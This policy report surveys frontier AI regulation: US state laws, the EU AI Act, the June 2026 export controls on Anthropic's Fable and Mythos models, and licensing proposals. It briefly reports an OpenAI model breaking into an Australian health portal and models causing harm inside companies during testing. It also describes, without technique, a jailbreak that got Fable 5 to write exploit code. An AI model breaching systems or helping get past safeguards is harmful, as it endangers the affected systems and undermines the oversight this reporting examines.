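| Main duties | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce risks; secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | File a disclosure statement; publish a safety framework and reports on models |
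| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

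The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise billions and train a frontier model with almost no revenue. In California it would still have to report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets fines only for large developers.

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework, explaining how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state does not approve the framework, but it can fine a large developer for breaking it, which gives the developer a reason to promise less.

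New York's law comes closest to creating a register of developers. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company and, if privately held, its owners. Large developers also share the cost of running the system.

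In November 2026 the state opened an online portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that the state can take action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson would not say how. A new office called DIGIT will oversee the developers. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review the developers' safety frameworks and independently evaluate advanced systems.

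Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports are similar to California's, but it adds independent compliance audits. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that large developers will need one every year from 2028. These audits could reveal that a company has not done what it promised in its framework, which the company has little reason to admit. They would be less useful for judging whether the promises were adequate.

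### Who can say no, and when

None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. In the EU, a developer that plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP must tell the Commission, but can then train and release the model without approval. In New York, a developer must file its statement first, but does not need approval for the model. California has no equivalent filing and lets developers publish the report on a new model on the day they release it.

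The EU rules are therefore closest to notification, with safety standards attached. The Commission can later have a model restricted or withdrawn, but only after finding a reason to. Models can therefore proceed even when the AI Office is overworked, whereas nuclear projects have to wait for the NRC's approval.

The timing matters most for open-weight models. A power to refuse them is much less useful after release than before it, because a recall cannot remove the copies that people have downloaded.

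The company decides whether to release a system. Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is reasonable advice, but the company judging the danger also bears the commercial cost of withholding the system.

New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would not have needed approval, but releasing such a model would have been unlawful even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The final version dropped the ban.

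### Industry's objections and the replies

New York amended its Act partly because of concerns that it was vague. When Hochul signed the first version, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on compute spending with the revenue test, which, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, reduced the number of companies with the fullest duties. The objection to vagueness was fair, since no one had a settled way to decide when a risk became unreasonable. But lowering the fines did not make the law clearer,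 and legislators could have answered the objection by defining the risk more precisely.

Companies complained that the EU's AI Act was burdensome and unclear, and more than 40 European business leaders asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The European Commission published guidelines that month partly to answer such criticism, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission did not delay the duties for models with systemic risk. The EU later postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

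Meta refused to sign the code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission treats signing as optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the same duties. Meta can therefore choose its own methods, as it wanted, but is less certain that the AI Office will accept them.

Companies also object to following several laws at once. If a developer discovered a serious incident at noon on 1 March 2027, it could have to report to New York by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. The EU's deadline under the code would fall between 3 and 16 March, depending on the harm. The developer could prepare one report for the earliest deadline, but the laws define incidents differently, so its lawyers would first have to check each definition. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office will be able to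 accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own incident reports, and California's law allows something similar. This will help only if the federal government writes such rules, and some in Washington would rather stop the states from regulating AI at all.

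## The US export controls of June 2026 and the unpublished review framework

Congress has never passed a law requiring official approval for an AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models out of public use by requiring an export licence for them. Two weeks later OpenAI held back most of a launch at officials' request. Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that firms wait for government consent that no statute requires.

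### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before such tools spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

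White House officials were already considering whether to vet such models. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory. In May, Trump backed away from a draft that would have given the government 90 days of early access, because he did not want to slow innovation.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

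This threshold is based on capability instead of training compute, but because it is classified, developers cannot check their own models against it. The tests also don't cover other dangers, so the scheme could miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers could decline to take part.

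Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction. The requirement did contradict the order politically, but the two are legally compatible, because section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a new licensing power into that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on section 3(c) there.

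### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

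The government learned of Amazon's report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, reproduced in News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

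Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. But it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

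### How an export licence reached users at home

Export law normally covers things that leave the country, but the weights of these closed models did not have to leave. Three things together made the letter apply to American users.

The Commerce Department can control a product without publishing a regulation by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain dealings now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

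Export law also treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in Chicago, the law deems this an export to France. (Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign.) The letter applied this idea to the use of a model, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the engineer, or its own foreign employees, ask Fable a question.

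American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Dawn reports that Lutnick named China and Russia as examples.

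Mayer Brown considered much of this new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had concluded that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

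The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about particular countries. Officials could reply that a list of countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent might open an account from Canada. But the same agent could claim to be American, and a nationality rule would not prevent this unless Anthropic checked passports.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that officials don't necessarily put is-informed letters through the interagency review they use for licences. His statement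 does not show that the Act allows the department to skip the process the members cited.

Courts may never settle these points. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued partly on the first ground. If officials lift a restriction, such a lawsuit often ends because a judge has nothing left to suspend, though a court may still hear the case if officials could easily reimpose the restriction.

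### The 2025 rule on model weights

The administration had already abandoned a narrower control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but it did not cover published weights. Because it controlled the export of weights, a foreign customer could send questions to a model on an American server without a licence.

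In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. It stopped enforcing the control on weights, though Reddie notes that the entry remains in the regulations. Any developer could compare its training run with the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the letter of June 2026 named two models, and other developers could not tell from it whether their models might be named next.

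### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June to negotiate. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable remained restricted.

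Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models. The text in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* covers exports, transfers and deemed exports alike. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to three things:

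- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding more often.

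These terms resemble the continuing conditions of a licence, and they extend to models Anthropic had not yet built. After the formal requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI never received such a letter, but two White House offices asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had already been on the market for three days when Lutnick acted.

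OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It complied because it thought this was the strongest path to wider availability. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

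### Voluntary review or de facto licence?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone, because the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and determines when the public can have it. The institute sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which made a request to OpenAI voluntary in name only. The author, Adam Conner, made a similar case in the legal publication *Lawfare*. Journalists were using the word "licensing" earlier. On the day of the first letter, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) described Anthropic as being in a "Commerce Department licensing regime".

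Administration officials describe an optional route backed by existing powers. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's pathway. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the alarm, Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that its decision on Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call".

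That answer is largely a concession to the critics. Lutnick's letter legally required a licence only for foreign users, but in practice everyone needed one. OpenAI waited without a legal duty to do so, and its explanation suggests that it expected a refusal to cause a longer delay. Still, two companies in one summer are weak evidence of a pattern. Whether the practice lasts depends on what happens when a developer refuses, and officials may be less willing to act against a company whose model has raised no specific concern.

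### The case for acting quickly

By 12 June, officials had been told that researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable. Fable shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials could not be sure how much more the technique would unlock. If it had unlocked everything, attackers could have started using it that weekend. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

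A pause is also easier to justify for a closed model than for many other things the government might suppress. When a judge stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of the hydrogen bomb, other people could still work out the same facts. Switching off Fable removed it from use, and Anthropic could switch it back on if the concern proved unfounded.

The benefit of the shutdown depended on what attackers could do without the model. Anthropic says that in its own tests, eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all produced the same exploit demonstration. If so, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, while defenders who were using Mythos lost access to it. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the government has not published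 the evaluation behind its decision.

Acting on incomplete evidence was reasonable for the first few days. Keeping Fable offline for 19 days is harder to defend, because Anthropic said publicly on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws, and officials could have tested that claim quickly.

### The objection from arbitrary power

Many people who want dangerous models controlled do not trust officials to decide case by case. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting officials help choose early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Department of Defense had designated it a supply-chain risk.

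The Center for American Progress gives two examples of what secret discretion would allow. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which his family had invested. Neither is publicly known to have happened, but the public might not find out if either did.

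The events of June do not prove that officials retaliated against Anthropic. The company had a highly capable cyber model with a reported jailbreak, and officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel. They gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, but Anthropic had reportedly already turned down a request.

The power can affect a company's behavior even if officials never abuse it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has strong reason to avoid a sudden shutdown of its best product. It may therefore accept conditions that officials could not lawfully impose, without a court ever reviewing them.

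The table compares the two arrangements with a nuclear licence, which rests on a statute and published rules.

| | Nuclear licence | Export controls on Anthropic | Voluntary framework |
|--|--|--|--|
| Criteria | Published | None published | Classified threshold |
| Reasons | Normally in writing before suspension or revocation | A general security risk, without technical details | No duty to publish results |
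| Deadline | 18 months for a new reactor | None for lifting the controls | Up to 30 days of early access |
| Appeal | Agency hearing, then a court | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | None in the order |
| Equal treatment | Same rules for similar applicants | Two named models from one company | Impossible to check while the text is secret |

The objection is therefore stronger against the June 2026 system than against licensing itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a licence immediately when public safety requires it, and the licensee can contest the decision afterwards. Congress could give officials a similar emergency power over AI models. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary one, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

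A statute would not remove the danger entirely. Officials with a grudge could still delay an application or read a vague criterion harshly, but they would have to give reasons, which a judge could compare with how they had treated other companies.

### The framework and the White House accord

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to the White House to discuss it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration refused to disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the text by September, while officials had largely left out open-source developers. Knowing the standard lets a company design its model and testing schedule to meet it instead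 of guessing what it requires.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

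The government has good reason to keep part of the framework secret. Published test questions would help developers train a model to pass them, and detailed results might show attackers what a model can do. Neither risk justifies hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can contest it. Nuclear regulators publish the quantities of material that trigger their security rules but withhold the details of the attack that guards must be able to defeat.

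The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published that day, listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the White House had added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and set up a board committee, the Associated Press and other outlets reported. Trump called it morally binding, but breaking it would not be illegal.

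## Proposals for an AI licence, from 2023 to the bills of 2026

Executives, researchers and legislators have proposed several versions of a general AI licence since 2023, and they disagree about whether an official should be able to refuse a model. Creating such a licence would need an Act of Congress, and neither the White House accord nor the export controls of June did so.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

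Sam Altman of OpenAI brought the idea to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules on particular uses of AI. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI.

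*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, appeared two months after the 2023 hearing. It gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might not be enough: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and a way to enforce the standards, with a licence as the strictest option. Critics of licensing noticed that several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

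The senators who led the hearing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework that September. An independent body would license companies that developed "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. People harmed by AI could also sue. The framework set no threshold, so a developer could not have told whether its model was sophisticated enough to need a licence.

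ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposed a more elaborate scheme in *A Narrow Path* (2024). A national regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

- A compute licence would let a company run a large data centre, on condition that it checked who its customers were.
- A training licence would let a developer train a model above a set threshold.
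- An application licence would let someone build on a licensed model in a way that made it much more capable, for example by connecting it to tools that let it work alone for days.

A developer that never applied for a training licence would still have to rent or own chips, so the compute licence would give the regulator another way to find it. The application licence would be the hardest to run, because far more companies build applications than train frontier models, and a company may not know beforehand how much capability its changes will add.

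### S. 2938: compulsory tests that no model can fail

Hawley and Blumenthal left the licence out of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which they introduced on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a model for use in commerce that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the programme needed, including the training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

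The department would test for loss of control, deception and usefulness to foreign adversaries, among other things, and send the developer a report. But no clause lets it block the release of a model that does badly. A developer that had supplied everything required could release a model that the department had just found capable of helping someone make a pathogen. The bill also doesn't define taking part in the testing. If it meant waiting until the tests were over, slow testing could delay a release as a slow licence does.

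The bill's sponsors intended the programme partly to produce evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and develop options as drastic as nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The secretary could propose a better trigger than 10^26 operations, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, so the trigger would be harder to update than the EU's. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists two co-sponsors and no action since the bill went to committee.

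### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, combining a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. They announced it early in September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

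The ban covers artificial superintelligence, which no official could permit. The bill defines it as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The pause covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. By that description, a developer could keep selling an existing model but could not retrain it to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. It might still be able to add a separate filter, as Anthropic did with Fable, if training the filter took fewer than 10^25 operations.

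The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, with no set end date. Refusing to staff the department would prolong the pause, so even a president who opposed regulation would have a reason to appoint people.

Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it to the public. The charter would apply to the company, like a bank's authorisation, and the final approval would apply to the product, like a medicine's.

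A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The proposed 20 years is twice the maximum for wilfully holding plutonium without a licence, and recklessness is easier to prove than wilfulness.

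### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would license the auditors instead of the developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November.

Developers would have to register, publish a safety framework, pay for annual audits and report incidents. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the Act is aimed at developers with revenue above $50 million, with a stricter tier above $5 billion. Companies in the stricter tier would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would continuously assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, and could see unredacted records at any time.

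If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The secretary could then issue an emergency order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, says the order could suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or the developer's own use of it. The power over the developer's own use matters because a model can cause harm from inside the company, as several did during testing in 2026. The Act sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53.

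This reverses the default under a licence, because a developer can go ahead unless the secretary finds an imminent danger, which the government must show. A verifier that reached its conclusion at noon on Monday could lawfully wait until noon on Thursday to refer the case, and the model could keep running in the meantime.

Senate leaders have discussed a power that would apply earlier, letting the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe. In September, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to create this power, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which draws on Reuters. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court.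 The negotiators had not published a text or settled who would test the models. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

A power to block releases is not quite the same as a licensing requirement. If a developer can publish weights unless officials object, officials have to learn of the model and test it before release. The draft would need a waiting period to make the power useful against open-weight models.

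### Australia's plan of November 2026

Australia's government acted after an OpenAI model broke into a government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI did not report the breach until September, when it emailed a general address that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists six duties:

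- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards

A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government has not yet set the threshold, the fines or a start date, and it did not announce a licence for models. Soon afterwards, a parliamentary committee recommended a licence for data centres and similar infrastructure. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the licence would enforce standards on power, water and location, so it would do little by itself to control what a company trained in a data centre. The committee also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

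The government has accepted a review's advice to consider changing criminal law as well. One suggestion is an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the offence as applying when a model does something harmful and its developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would add a rule triggered by harm to the preventive ones.

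### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Trigger | Act licensed | Authority | Grounds for refusal | Penalty |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Developing the model | Independent oversight body | Not meeting the conditions on testing, risk and reporting | Enforcement by the body; private lawsuits |
| S. 2938, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None, but deployment requires taking part in tests | Department of Energy | Not taking part or withholding material | At least $1 million a day |
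| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10^25 operations or more | Building or selling advanced AI; deploying each system | New Department of AI | Breaking rules the department has yet to write; superintelligence in every case | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties rising by revenue | Verifying developers' safety | Commerce Department | No prior approval of models; suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction of the model |
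| Senate draft, 2026 | Most advanced models | None, but the government can block a release | Not settled | A finding that the model is unsafe | Blocked release |
| Australian plan, 2026 | "Frontier AI", not yet defined | None | New AI safety regulator | None announced | "Significant penalties", not yet set |

Only the 2023 framework and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require developers to get a licence in the full sense, and neither has finished criteria. The criteria in S. 2938 are clear because they depend only on whether the developer cooperated.

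### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He thought licensing would protect them from that competition.

Compliance costs small companies proportionately more. If a licence cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, and 10 per cent for one earning $100 million. But a start-up that trains a frontier model must already raise hundreds of millions of dollars for chips, so this cost would seldom decide whether it could compete. Delay could hurt it more, because it may have nothing to sell while it waits for approval, whereas an established company can keep selling its previous model.

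In 2023, Altman proposed setting the threshold high enough to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. The bill from Obernolte and his co-sponsors varies the duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This helps small companies but has the same weakness as the revenue tests in California and New York.

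Sanders and Casar answer that the largest companies already have too much control. Sanders said that a "handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules, and Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". But their pause could protect the current leaders while it lasted, because models already on the market would stay there and no newcomer could train a rival above 10^25 operations.

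### Capture and delay

An agency that depends on companies for information and hires from them may come to share their outlook, which is known as regulatory capture. The 2023 framework would have set strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Sanders and Casar propose an advisory board of independent experts. Both measures help against bias, but neither ensures that the agency can hire enough people who understand the models. The head of the Australian Computer Society raised this staffing problem with Australia's plan, asking about the specialists who would test models, "Where are those people in the plan?"

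An understaffed licensing agency would build up a backlog. Suppose ten developers each submit four models a year, and each review takes one team three months. The agency would need 40 × 3 = 120 team-months a year, or ten teams. With five teams, it would finish 20 reviews a year and the backlog would grow by 20. Officials could shorten reviews for minor updates, but they would need a way to tell minor updates from major ones before testing them.

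The FRONTIER Act avoids the queue by using private verifiers and letting models proceed by default. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, praised Sanders and Casar for seeing the need to act quickly but said they had overlooked options like this, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Like other private regulators, verifiers may be lenient if developers choose and pay them. The bill prohibits verifiers from making material misrepresentations, but an assessment can be careless or overly trusting without containing a lie.

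### Rivals abroad

President Trump treats AI as a race with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, adding that the United States was well ahead. Critics argue that if American developers stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States will lose its lead and the dangerous systems will be built anyway.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and would make such a ban the aim of American policy, including export controls. But the pause would start immediately, whether or not any other country agreed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports an enforceable deal with China, praised the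 sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The objection is strongest against the pause on training, which stops research at the frontier, and weaker against a licence to deploy. A developer that needs permission only to release a model can keep improving it and start on the next one while officials decide, so with a two-month review it loses two months of sales but much less of its technical lead. The objection also depends on the leading country being able to control what it builds. If Sanders is right that developers are losing control of their systems, Americans would be the first people in danger if their country reached superintelligence before others.

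An American licence could also bind some foreign companies. Australia plans to regulate any frontier company that wants to operate there, and the United States is a much larger market. The licence would not bind foreign governments or foreign companies that sell only in their own countries.

### What counts as superintelligence?

A company can calculate whether it has used 10^25 operations, but it is much harder to decide whether a system exceeds human performance "across most domains". That depends on which domains count and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist. A model might beat most people at written tests and still be unable to run a small shop. The proposal could send someone to prison for 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

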